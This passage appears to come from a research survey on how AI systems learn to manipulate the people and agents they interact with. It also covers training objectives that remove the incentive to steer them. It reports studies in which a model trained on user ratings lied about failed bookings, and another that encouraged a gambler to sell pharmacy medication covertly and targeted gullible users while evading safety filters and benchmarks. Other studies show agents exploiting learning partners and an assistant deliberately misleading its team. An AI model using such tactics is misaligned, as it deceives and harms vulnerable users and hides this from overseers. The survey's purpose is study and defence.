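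The simulation shows that Q-learning can find and use a way to change people if one exists. It doesn't show how easily real people polarise, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to respond that way. They based this response on work by Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. That finding doesn't show whether any platform's recommender has learned to cause this reaction.

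*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) studies a different risk, in which the designer deliberately rewards a recommender for changing users' opinions. Sparr says the simulations are not meant to prove that this happens now, or that current methods could do it.

A real platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained for long-term clicks or to one trained only for the next click. It could later show both groups the same varied selection of posts and compare what they choose. If the first group's interests had narrowed more, the likely cause would be that their recommender planned ahead. Finding that users' interests had narrowed, without this comparison, wouldn't be enough. Russell may be right about deployed systems, but his article and these simulations don't establish it.

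### Language models trained on user ratings

Companies can also train a language model directly on its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this might teach a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second.

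They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

- Users who struggled with a harmful habit asked for support, and those who could be swayed gave high ratings to encouragement.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, and had a good experience if they did.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

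Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. In one conversation, it encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to sell medication from her pharmacy and told her how to avoid being noticed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

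The false booking claims count as manipulation under the disclosure criterion, because a user who learned they were false would no longer be satisfied. Encouraging a gambler is harder to classify. Someone looking for permission to gamble might welcome the encouragement even after learning that the model was optimizing only for a good rating. Williams and colleagues call all these behaviours "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploits weaknesses people already have and doesn't need to change what they want.

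### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the support conversations with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

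Such a small minority can matter because the model can tell users apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses l with anyone else. If the model can't distinguish them and a share v is gameable, the harmful reply pays on average only if

vg > (1 − v)l.

If 2% of users are gameable (v), a model that manipulates everyone makes a net gain only if the gain from each gameable user (g) is more than 49 times the loss from each other user (l). A model that recognises gameable users can manipulate only them, so it gains g from each one and avoids the loss, however few there are.

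In the main experiment, the model received a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A follow-up removed that description and used equal numbers of both kinds of user, whose profiles differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the ones described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful.

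In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages and no profile, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes, but 75% of conversations with gameable users still became harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

This is a reason to be more cautious about user ratings than about ratings from paid annotators. A model may have a lot of information about a user, but it usually has none about the annotator who will rate its reply, so with annotators it can learn only tricks that work on them in general.

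### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues added examples from standard safety datasets to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but none of these methods was clearly the best. In the support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model being trained still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that got through.

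The booking conversations show another way a filter can fail. The researchers told the filter that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding an error was deception. The trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. It still avoided admitting the error, but this tactic is harder for a filter or a user to detect.

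Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behavior. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the support conversations safer, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

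The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. We don't know whether this reasoning reflected how the model chose its replies.

The experiments can't establish how often this would happen in real products, because the users were simulated and some of the situations were artificial, such as the booking tool that always failed. Conversations of up to ten turns didn't make the model significantly more harmful, though the researchers think their training method was too unstable at that length to tell. But the results show that the training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users if those users' ratings reward it.

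### Evidence from real people

Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and others, models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The study supports the general worry about manipulation, but it concerns mistakes about facts and code and doesn't test whether a model picks out vulnerable users.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much those tactics change people's beliefs and decisions. Both measures matter for models trained on ratings,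 because a tactic may be rare overall but common with the people it works on.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to manipulation varied with how the model framed its message, which casts doubt on the idea that users divide neatly into those who can be manipulated and those who can't. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people exposed repeatedly tended to recover less.

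If susceptibility depends on framing, a model trained on ratings could learn which framing works on each user, and may not need to find gullible people. The share of users at risk could then be much larger than 2%. To detect this, a tester would have to compare different people and also give the same person the same request in several framings.

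## Agents that plan around how their partners learn

A chatbot trained on ratings can learn which replies a user will reward without modeling how those replies change her. An agent whose partner is also learning can go further and influence what the partner learns, because the partner learns from the agent's actions. Researchers call this opponent shaping when the agent chooses its actions for that purpose, even if the two aren't opponents. Much of this work aims to help learning agents cooperate, but the same method can leave a partner worse off than if neither side had ever cooperated.

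### Why naive learners stop cooperating

The prisoner's dilemma is again the usual test, here with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3.

A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that define the learner's policy, θ₂ for those that define the partner's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the learner's expected payoff. After each batch of games, the learner takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

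θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here α sets the size of the step, and ∇₁ is the slope with respect to the learner's own policy.

Suppose the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds. The agent defects whenever the partner has just defected. When the partner has just cooperated, the agent returns the favour with probability r. The agent therefore cooperates in a share ry of rounds, and over many rounds the average payoffs are

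V₁ = 1 + (3 − r)y for the agent and
V₂ = 1 + (3r − 1)y for the partner.

Returning a favour only lowers a naive agent's payoff. That payoff falls at the rate y as r rises, so the agent lowers r. The partner's payoff changes at the rate 3r − 1 as y rises, so the partner learns to cooperate more while r is above 1/3 and less once r is below 1/3. The agent keeps lowering r, the partner eventually stops cooperating, and both end up with 1 point per round.

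### The correction in LOLA

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take a step of size η, and looks for a policy that will do well after that step. It tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

Foerster and colleagues approximate this by adding one term to the naive update, whose direction becomes

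∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁).

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the partner's next learning step. Their product is large when the agent can teach the partner something that benefits the agent.

In the example, the agent gains 3 − r for each unit of extra cooperation, and raising r makes the partner's slope steeper by 3. A LOLA agent therefore adjusts r in the direction of

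−y + 3η(3 − r).

If the partner cooperates half the time and the agent returns half the favours, this comes to −0.5 + 7.5η, so the agent becomes more generous if η is above about 0.07. If the partner doesn't learn, η is zero and the agent behaves like a naive learner.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists among LOLA's successes that two LOLA agents trained together on the repeated dilemma learned tit-for-tat. It lists as weaknesses that LOLA has to know the partner's learning rule, that its estimates of the extra term are noisy, and that it considers only the partner's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues found no significant advantage in having an agent model its partner as a LOLA agent too.

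### A simpler rule

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets much of the same effect without the awkward second derivative. It uses a standard quantity called the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average of what the agent might have done in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent, A₁. Advantage Alignment also uses the advantage for the partner, A₂, and replaces A₁ with

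A₁ + βH A₂.

H is the sum of the agent's own advantages so far, with less weight on older ones, and β is a number the designer sets. The rule favours actions that help the partner if the past has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

This works because the partner's training credits its earlier actions with the rewards that follow them. If the agent cooperates right after the partner does, the partner becomes more likely to cooperate again. Helping a partner that has just defected would reinforce the defection.

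If we ignore later effects, an agent that cooperates half the time gets half a point less than average by cooperating in this round, and its partner gets 1.5 points more than average. The adjusted advantage of cooperating is therefore −0.5 + 1.5βH, so the agent learns to cooperate where βH is above 1/3 and to defect where it is below.

The rule requires an estimate of what the partner gains from each action, though not access to the partner's policy. Its derivation also assumes that the partner's choices fit a particular formula, in which better actions are chosen more often. Both conditions are reasonable between two similar programs but harder to meet with a commuter, whose reasons for taking the train the assistant may not know.

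### Extortion

The example also contains an older result that is less favourable to the partner. Relative to the 1 point that each player would get from mutual defection, the agent gains (3 − r)y and the partner gains (3r − 1)y. If the agent returns 60% of favours, these gains are 2.4y and 0.8y, so the agent gains exactly three times as much as its partner, however the partner plays.

Press and Dyson proved in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce such a ratio without the other's consent. They called these strategies zero-determinant because a step in the proof sets a determinant to zero. With the payoffs used here, the result follows directly because the agent's rate of cooperation is always 0.6 times the partner's, and each act of cooperation has a fixed cost and a fixed benefit.

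A partner that adapts will give in to extortion. Its payoff rises the more it cooperates, so it learns to cooperate in every round, which earns it 1.8 points and the extortioner 3.4. Press and Dyson concluded that only a partner who understands what the other player is doing can do better, by refusing to cooperate until the terms improve. The extortioner only has to assume that the partner will try to increase its own payoff, so it doesn't need a detailed model of the partner.

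Extortion is limited because a partner that always defects gets at least 1 point per round, so it has no reason to accept less. As r falls towards 1/3, the payoffs approach 3.67 for the agent and 1 for the partner. No strategy in this game can earn more than 3.67 from a partner that averages at least 1.

### Shaping a small language model

LOLA and extortion come from settings simple enough to analyse with formulas. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models could shape one another through play alone. They trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on repeated games with two actions each. The models answered with a single letter and could not talk to each other.

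The ShapeLLM method organises training into trials. In each trial, a shaper and a naive learner play five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel copies of the game. The naive learner's prompt contains the rules and the last round's moves, and the learner updates after every episode to raise its reward in that episode. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of every outcome in the trial so far, such as how often both defected. The shaper updates only after the trial ends, to raise its total reward across all five episodes. An action that loses the shaper points in the first episode can therefore raise its total if it changes how the partner plays in the fourth. The shaper never has access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

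The five games had these payoffs, with the shaper's first in each pair.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both first | Shaper first, partner second | Shaper second, partner first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve, go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
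| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Altered dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table gives average points per round over the 100 games each pair played after training. The shaping results come from five training runs per game with different random seeds. For pairs without a shaper, chicken, the stag hunt and the altered dilemma had ten runs each.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
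|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Altered dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

### Worse than extortion

To average 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper must have defected against a cooperating partner in at least 96% of rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that this score is higher than any zero-determinant extortioner could get. The partner averaged 0.10, a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. If we apply the disclosure criterion to programs, this is a clear case of manipulation, because a self-interested partner that knew what the shaper was doing would defect.

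Early in training, both models cooperated a good deal. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. The partner didn't recover, probably because by then it hardly ever tried defecting and so had little experience of how much better it would do by defecting. If so, the shaper exploited a weakness in how the partner learned, and the result might not last against a partner that kept experimenting.

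Partners that started out more cooperative earned slightly less. The researchers varied the letters that stood for the two actions to get partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. These partners earned 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points, respectively.

Matching pennies directly tests prediction, because one player wins by matching the other's choice. Two naive learners stayed close to even. A shaper scored 0.99, which means it matched its partner in about 99.5% of rounds, split equally between heads and tails. The partner therefore chose heads and tails about equally often, which would give each choice about 1 bit of entropy if we consider only those frequencies. But given the shaper's choice, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remained about the partner's.

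In chicken, each pair of naive learners ended up with one always swerving and the other always going straight. The shaper went straight from early in training, and its partner learned to swerve.

### The same method in a friendlier game

In nine out of ten runs of the stag hunt, two naive learners settled for hares, since hunting stag alone earns nothing. With a shaper, every run ended with both agents hunting stag. The shaper's best outcome was also its partner's, so it gained nothing at its partner's expense.

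The only change in the altered dilemma is that the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 6, so the partner has the same incentive to defect as before. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection, but the shaper taught its partner to cooperate. The shaper's 5.88 points include the bonus and would be worth only about 3 in the original game, but the partner's 2.86 is a real gain over the 1 point it earned without a shaper. The results from both dilemmas are good evidence that the ability to shape a partner is neither helpful nor harmful in itself, since the shaper's payoffs determined whether it helped or harmed.

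Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a more obvious way to make a shaper helpful, which is to reward it with the sum of both players' payoffs. They explain in a footnote that this moves the game's equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the partner defects. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The shaper adds 2 points to the sum by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so it always cooperates, and the partner gains a point for itself by defecting. In the altered dilemma, by contrast, the shaper gets nothing if it cooperates alone, so it has a reason to withhold cooperation from a partner that defects.

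That equilibrium describes a single round, however. Over many rounds, a shaper rewarded with the sum would earn 6 points per round from mutual cooperation and only 4 from letting its partner take advantage of it. It would still do best by returning cooperation and punishing defection, although each punishment would immediately reduce its reward by 2 points. Giving weight to the partner's welfare may therefore work better with a planning agent than the footnote suggests, but the footnote gives no training results to show whether a shaper would learn this strategy.

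### How much weight ShapeLLM can bear

To test whether the shaper's results came from having more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. But when the researchers changed the partner's initial habits by changing the letters that stood for its actions, the better-informed learner always lost, earning 1 to its partner's 3, while a shaper facing the same partner won.

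The check's count restarted with each episode, while the shaper's lasted for the whole trial, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from remembering earlier episodes and how much from training on the total across them.

The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game, and often for each partner, mainly to keep training stable. In matching pennies, they had to slow down the naive learners, because at the usual rate the learners settled on fixed choices. The results show that shaping is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would arise without such tuning.

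Garcia Segura and colleagues name three limits of their study. They tested one small model, and a larger one might be better at shaping or harder to shape. Their agents could only choose between fixed letters, while real agents could make promises or negotiate. The games also had two actions with clear payoffs, unlike most real dealings, where interests partly overlap.

Another limit is that the partner has to keep learning. In these experiments, it retrained on its own games after every 20 rounds. A deployed model that never retrains on its conversations can't be shaped in this way, although it may still adapt within a long conversation. The risk is greater when companies regularly retrain a system on its interactions with other agents, since those agents would partly determine the training data.

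### Shaping people

People keep learning, and nobody can fix their parameters before an experiment. Dezfouli and colleagues did something close to opponent shaping, though they don't use the term. As described earlier, they fitted a small network to people's choices, trained an adversary against the network and tested the adversary on new people.

The network's internal state summarises what a player has learned so far in the game. In two of the three tasks, the adversary received this state before each decision, so it could plan for how a reward given now would affect later choices. Training directly on people was impractical because the adversary needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps. In the experiments with people, the network ran in the background and updated its state after each choice, so the adversary could adjust to the individual.

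| Task | People whose choices trained the network | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target in 70% of trials on average, against 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned significantly more than a random one |
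| Trust game, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings than with a random trustee |

Unlike LOLA, the adversary can be built without knowing how its partner learns. When Dezfouli and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm in place of people, the adversary steered it to the target in 73.4% of choices. An earlier method did about as well, but its designers knew which algorithm it would face.

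Some of the adversary's tactics depended on small habits. Certain players tended to switch back to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary placed the other square's reward on the turn right after such an attempt, when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Consistent with this, *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 analysis using four-unit networks, found that in this task the adversary significantly shifted only the modelled behaviour that follows an unrewarded choice.

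In the key-pressing task, the adversary couldn't track each participant, so it relied on how people generally behave. People made more mistakes towards the end, so it placed more of the rare symbols there. It couldn't put them all at the end, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The researchers analysed only participants with fewer than 32 errors, so the averages exclude those who made the most errors.

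The trust game is the closest parallel to ShapeLLM, because the two trustees differed only in their reward. The selfish one received its earnings after each round. The fair one received nothing until the end, then lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals. If an investor sends 10 of the 20 units, they triple to 30, and the trustee can leave both players with 20 by returning 10. If the investor sends fewer than 5, the trustee ends up with less even if it returns nothing, so the fair trustee had to raise investment first.

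The network learned from people who faced random rewards or repayments, so its forecasts are least reliable in situations that rarely arose there, and the adversary may lead players into those situations. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem, and the trustees did only slightly worse with people than with the network. The gap could be larger in tasks with richer choices. The same set-up could also help designers audit a reward schedule before real users encounter it.

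### The same games with language models

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the choice task and the trust game with four language models, training a separate adversary for each. In the choice task, the models decided which of two planets to visit for gold coins, and both planets had the same number of rewards.

| Model | Chose the target before | Chose the target with the adversary |
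|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people, who chose the target in 70% of trials. These models tended to settle on one planet after a reward and stay there even when the rewards stopped. GPT-3.5 switched more often, which probably explains why its adversary had less success steering it.

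In the trust game the order was different. A trustee could earn at most 600 units over ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that the selfish trustee earned 273 against people and 377 against GPT-3.5, which kept investing when it got little back. Against Gemini 1.5, the trustee earned 205 and the model earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also finished ahead of the trustee, and rarely invested more than half of their units.

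The caution that made GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 hard to exploit also lowered what they and the fair trustee earned. Both models steadily reduced their investments even when they received moderate repayments. People did well with the same kind of trustee because they kept investing.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The change in ranking between tasks probably matters more. GPT-3.5 was the hardest to steer in one game and the easiest to exploit in the other, so a single test can't show that a model resists manipulation.

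### Rewarding an accurate model of the partner

Shaping requires some understanding of what the partner believes and how it will react, so training in either skill might improve the other. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found this in conversations between language models. One model tried to extract private information, such as which team an employee works in. The other had instructions to protect the information by leading the first to a false answer without arousing suspicion.

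The researchers trained the protecting model, Qwen3-14B, and tested it on cases where its partner already knew part of the answer. Rewarding it only for correctly working out what its partner knew raised its success at misleading the partner from 13% to 41%, and rewarding it only for misleading raised its accuracy about the partner's knowledge from 13% to 35%. Rewarding both worked best.

The purpose here was defensive, and the deceived partner was a program. The model was instructed to mislead in every case, and training in accuracy made it better at doing so. The result therefore doesn't show that such training makes an honest agent deceptive. But a developer who trains an assistant to understand people better, without rewarding it for steering them, should still expect it to steer them better if someone later asks it to.

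### An AI that lies to its team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested people in a more natural setting. They put 75 university students into teams of three to answer 25 trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers.

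For the first ten rounds, the AI was right three times in four. In the remaining fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how people's trust changes. One version used a model learned from data and significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams. The other used a simpler model from psychology and also seemed to lower the scores of its 12 teams, but the effect was not significant. The difference between the two versions was significant.

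Teams noticed the AI's errors and gave its answers fewer points as the errors added up, but by then it had already done much of the damage. They didn't get better at recognising their own best player. When Musaffar and colleagues gave the same records to language models and asked them to divide the points, the models' scores fell too.

The study compares each team's later rounds with its own earlier ones. No team worked with an assistant that gave as many wrong answers without planning them, so we can't say exactly how much of the harm came from manipulation rather than bad advice. The better model of trust led to more harm, which suggests but doesn't prove that planning mattered.

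### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its possible implications "quite staggering" in *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a press release from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where he worked. Both descriptions seem fair, because the laboratory games differ from ordinary life in ways that make steering easier in some respects and harder in others.

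The strongest reason for caution is that the choices mattered so little to participants. In the two-squares task, they received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward. Neither square was better, so they lost almost nothing by choosing the target. Someone choosing a mortgage or a doctor has her own reasons for preferring one option, which the adversary would have to overcome. None of these experiments measured how much the effect shrinks when one option is clearly better for the person.

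The participants also lacked several ordinary defences against manipulation. They couldn't look up the rewards elsewhere, ask a friend, or take a day to think, and the investors in the trust game couldn't choose another trustee. In the two-squares task and the trust game, the adversary also learned the result of each choice immediately. Musaffar and colleagues think their own attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it needs immediate and accurate feedback about who was right.

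Suspicion may also help. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people in five games trusted and cooperated with their partner less when they knew ChatGPT had made the partner's decisions. A selfish trustee might earn less from people who knew it was a program. But this general distrust also cost both players money, as GPT-4's caution did with the fair trustee. Knowing what a particular system is trying to achieve would help people more.

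In other ways, a large platform has more room to influence people than the adversary in the two-squares task had. The adversary could decide only when to place a fixed number of rewards over 100 choices. A platform decides what people see, in what order and in what words, often over years. It also doesn't need a network to stand in for its users, because it can test changes on millions of them and keep what works. This removes the main technical weakness of the laboratory method, the gap between the modelled person and the real one.

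Suppose the bus and the train are equally punctual overall, and the commuter's assistant can predict which days will be bad for each. It could recommend the bus only on days when the bus will be on time, and the train only on days when the train will be late. If she mostly follows the recommendations, she will conclude from experience that the bus is more reliable, and she may then keep taking it without prompting. Every departure time the assistant shows is correct, so an investigator who checked its statements one by one would find nothing false. To detect the bias, the investigator would have to compare the days when the assistant recommended each option with the days when it didn't.

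## Choosing a training objective that does not reward steering

An assistant that steers people with true statements is hard to catch, so it would be better not to reward steering during training. Researchers have proposed several changes to the objective, each of which removes a particular incentive to steer but leaves others in place. Most also make the system less useful in some way.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

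The assistant's forecast of 0.95 scored well because the commuter saw it before she chose between the bus and the train. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees. The proposal is for an oracle, a program that can only answer questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets zero reward whether or not it was right.

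If F is the quantity to forecast and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

Here I is 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose forecast can't affect the outcome gets the highest average score by reporting what it really expects. A hidden answer can't affect anyone, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

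Suppose the assistant hides its forecast on one day in twenty, and on those days the commuter takes the bus with probability 0.6, as she always did. The honest forecast of 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.24, and the forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.3625. The prompt would still work on the other nineteen days, but those days don't count toward the loss.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains this with causal diagrams. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into the reward. When nobody reads it, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Either way, no path runs from the answer through people to the reward.

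The calculation for the commuter assumes that the prompts she reads don't affect what she does on days without one. If nineteen days of prompts make the bus a habit, she may take it with probability 0.9 on the twentieth day too, and the forecast of 0.95 then loses only 0.0925. Armstrong and O'Rorke avoid this by ending the episode after each answer, so that the oracle gains nothing from its effect on later ones. But a company that compared several models over a few months would restore the incentive to steer, unless it scored them on commuters who never see forecasts.

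### What withholding costs

An oracle trained in this way predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecasts, so its forecasts may be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only for hidden forecasts. A published forecast for this company would have been correct at 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

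A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it is more useful for some questions than for others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want forecasts that help us prevent what they predict. This kind of forecast is what people need for that purpose. It is much less useful to a driver who wants to know how long her trip will take once everyone else has seen the traffic forecast.

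It also has to be possible to score the hidden forecasts. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment and record the result even when nobody has seen the forecast. People must not respond to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden forecasts, so an assistant that hides one in twenty needs twenty days to collect as much training data as it would get in one day by hiding them all.

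*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests hiding the forecasts only in the system's planning model, so that people in the real world still get every answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents a similar idea with two copies of the world, where the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer. These versions are easier to run, but the system needs an accurate model of how people would behave without its forecasts.

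Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This prevents elaborate persuasion, but people still read the answer, so it can be self-fulfilling. An assistant that can say only "bus" or "train" may influence the commuter just as much as one that writes paragraphs.

### Whether a better scoring rule would be enough

Withholding forecasts would be unnecessary if some scoring rule gave honest forecasts the best expected score even when people read them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies whether such a rule exists. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is made.

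A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect the outcome. When people respond to forecasts, every such rule has situations in which a dishonest forecast scores best, even if people respond only mildly and exactly one honest forecast exists. These situations are typical. If we draw people's responses at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, setting aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

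The size of the error depends on the rule. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the score that a forecaster expects if it reports p and the true probability is p. Let f(p) again be the probability that the commuter takes the bus after seeing forecast p. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

With squared error, G′(p)/G″(p) equals p − ½, so the forecaster exaggerates by giving forecasts that are too far from 50%. In the earlier example, the commuter's chance of taking the bus on a wet day rose by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the forecast. The formula gives an error of 0.2 × 0.33, or about 7 points. Allowing for rounding, this matches the gap between the forecast of 83% and the 77% of wet days when she took the bus.

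We can shrink the error by choosing a G that curves much more sharply than it rises. If G′(p) is e^(Kp), the error is f′(p)/K, so we can make it as small as we like by raising K. But the penalty for a mistake then depends heavily on where the mistake occurs. To keep the error within one point for this commuter, K has to be 20, which makes the penalty for a small mistake near ⅔ 28 times as large as for the same mistake near ½. If she responded two and a half times as strongly, it would be about 4,000 times as large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has penalties that grow exponentially in this way. They warn that a program trained on such a rule may forecast poorly wherever the penalties are small.

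With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Every scoring rule leaves some error, and when the forecaster's influence is small, that error grows at least in proportion to the influence. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses to the forecast, the forecast that scored best under squared error was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The simulated responses were simple and linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasters.

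Honesty also doesn't settle which future the forecaster brings about. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each turn out to be right. The exponential rule, which makes the forecaster nearly honest, would favour the 90% forecast if p stands for the probability of a run, and the 10% forecast if p stands for the probability that the bank is safe. The designer's choice of what p stands for would in effect decide whether the bank is likely to survive, even if the designer thought it was only a matter of labelling.

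### Scoring only the error

The expected squared-error loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the commuter's true probability of taking the bus. The reward for steering comes from the second term, which falls as q approaches 0 or 1. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring forecasters only on an estimate of the first term.

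| Forecast and her response | Ordinary loss | Loss if the forecast is withheld | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, she carries on as before | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
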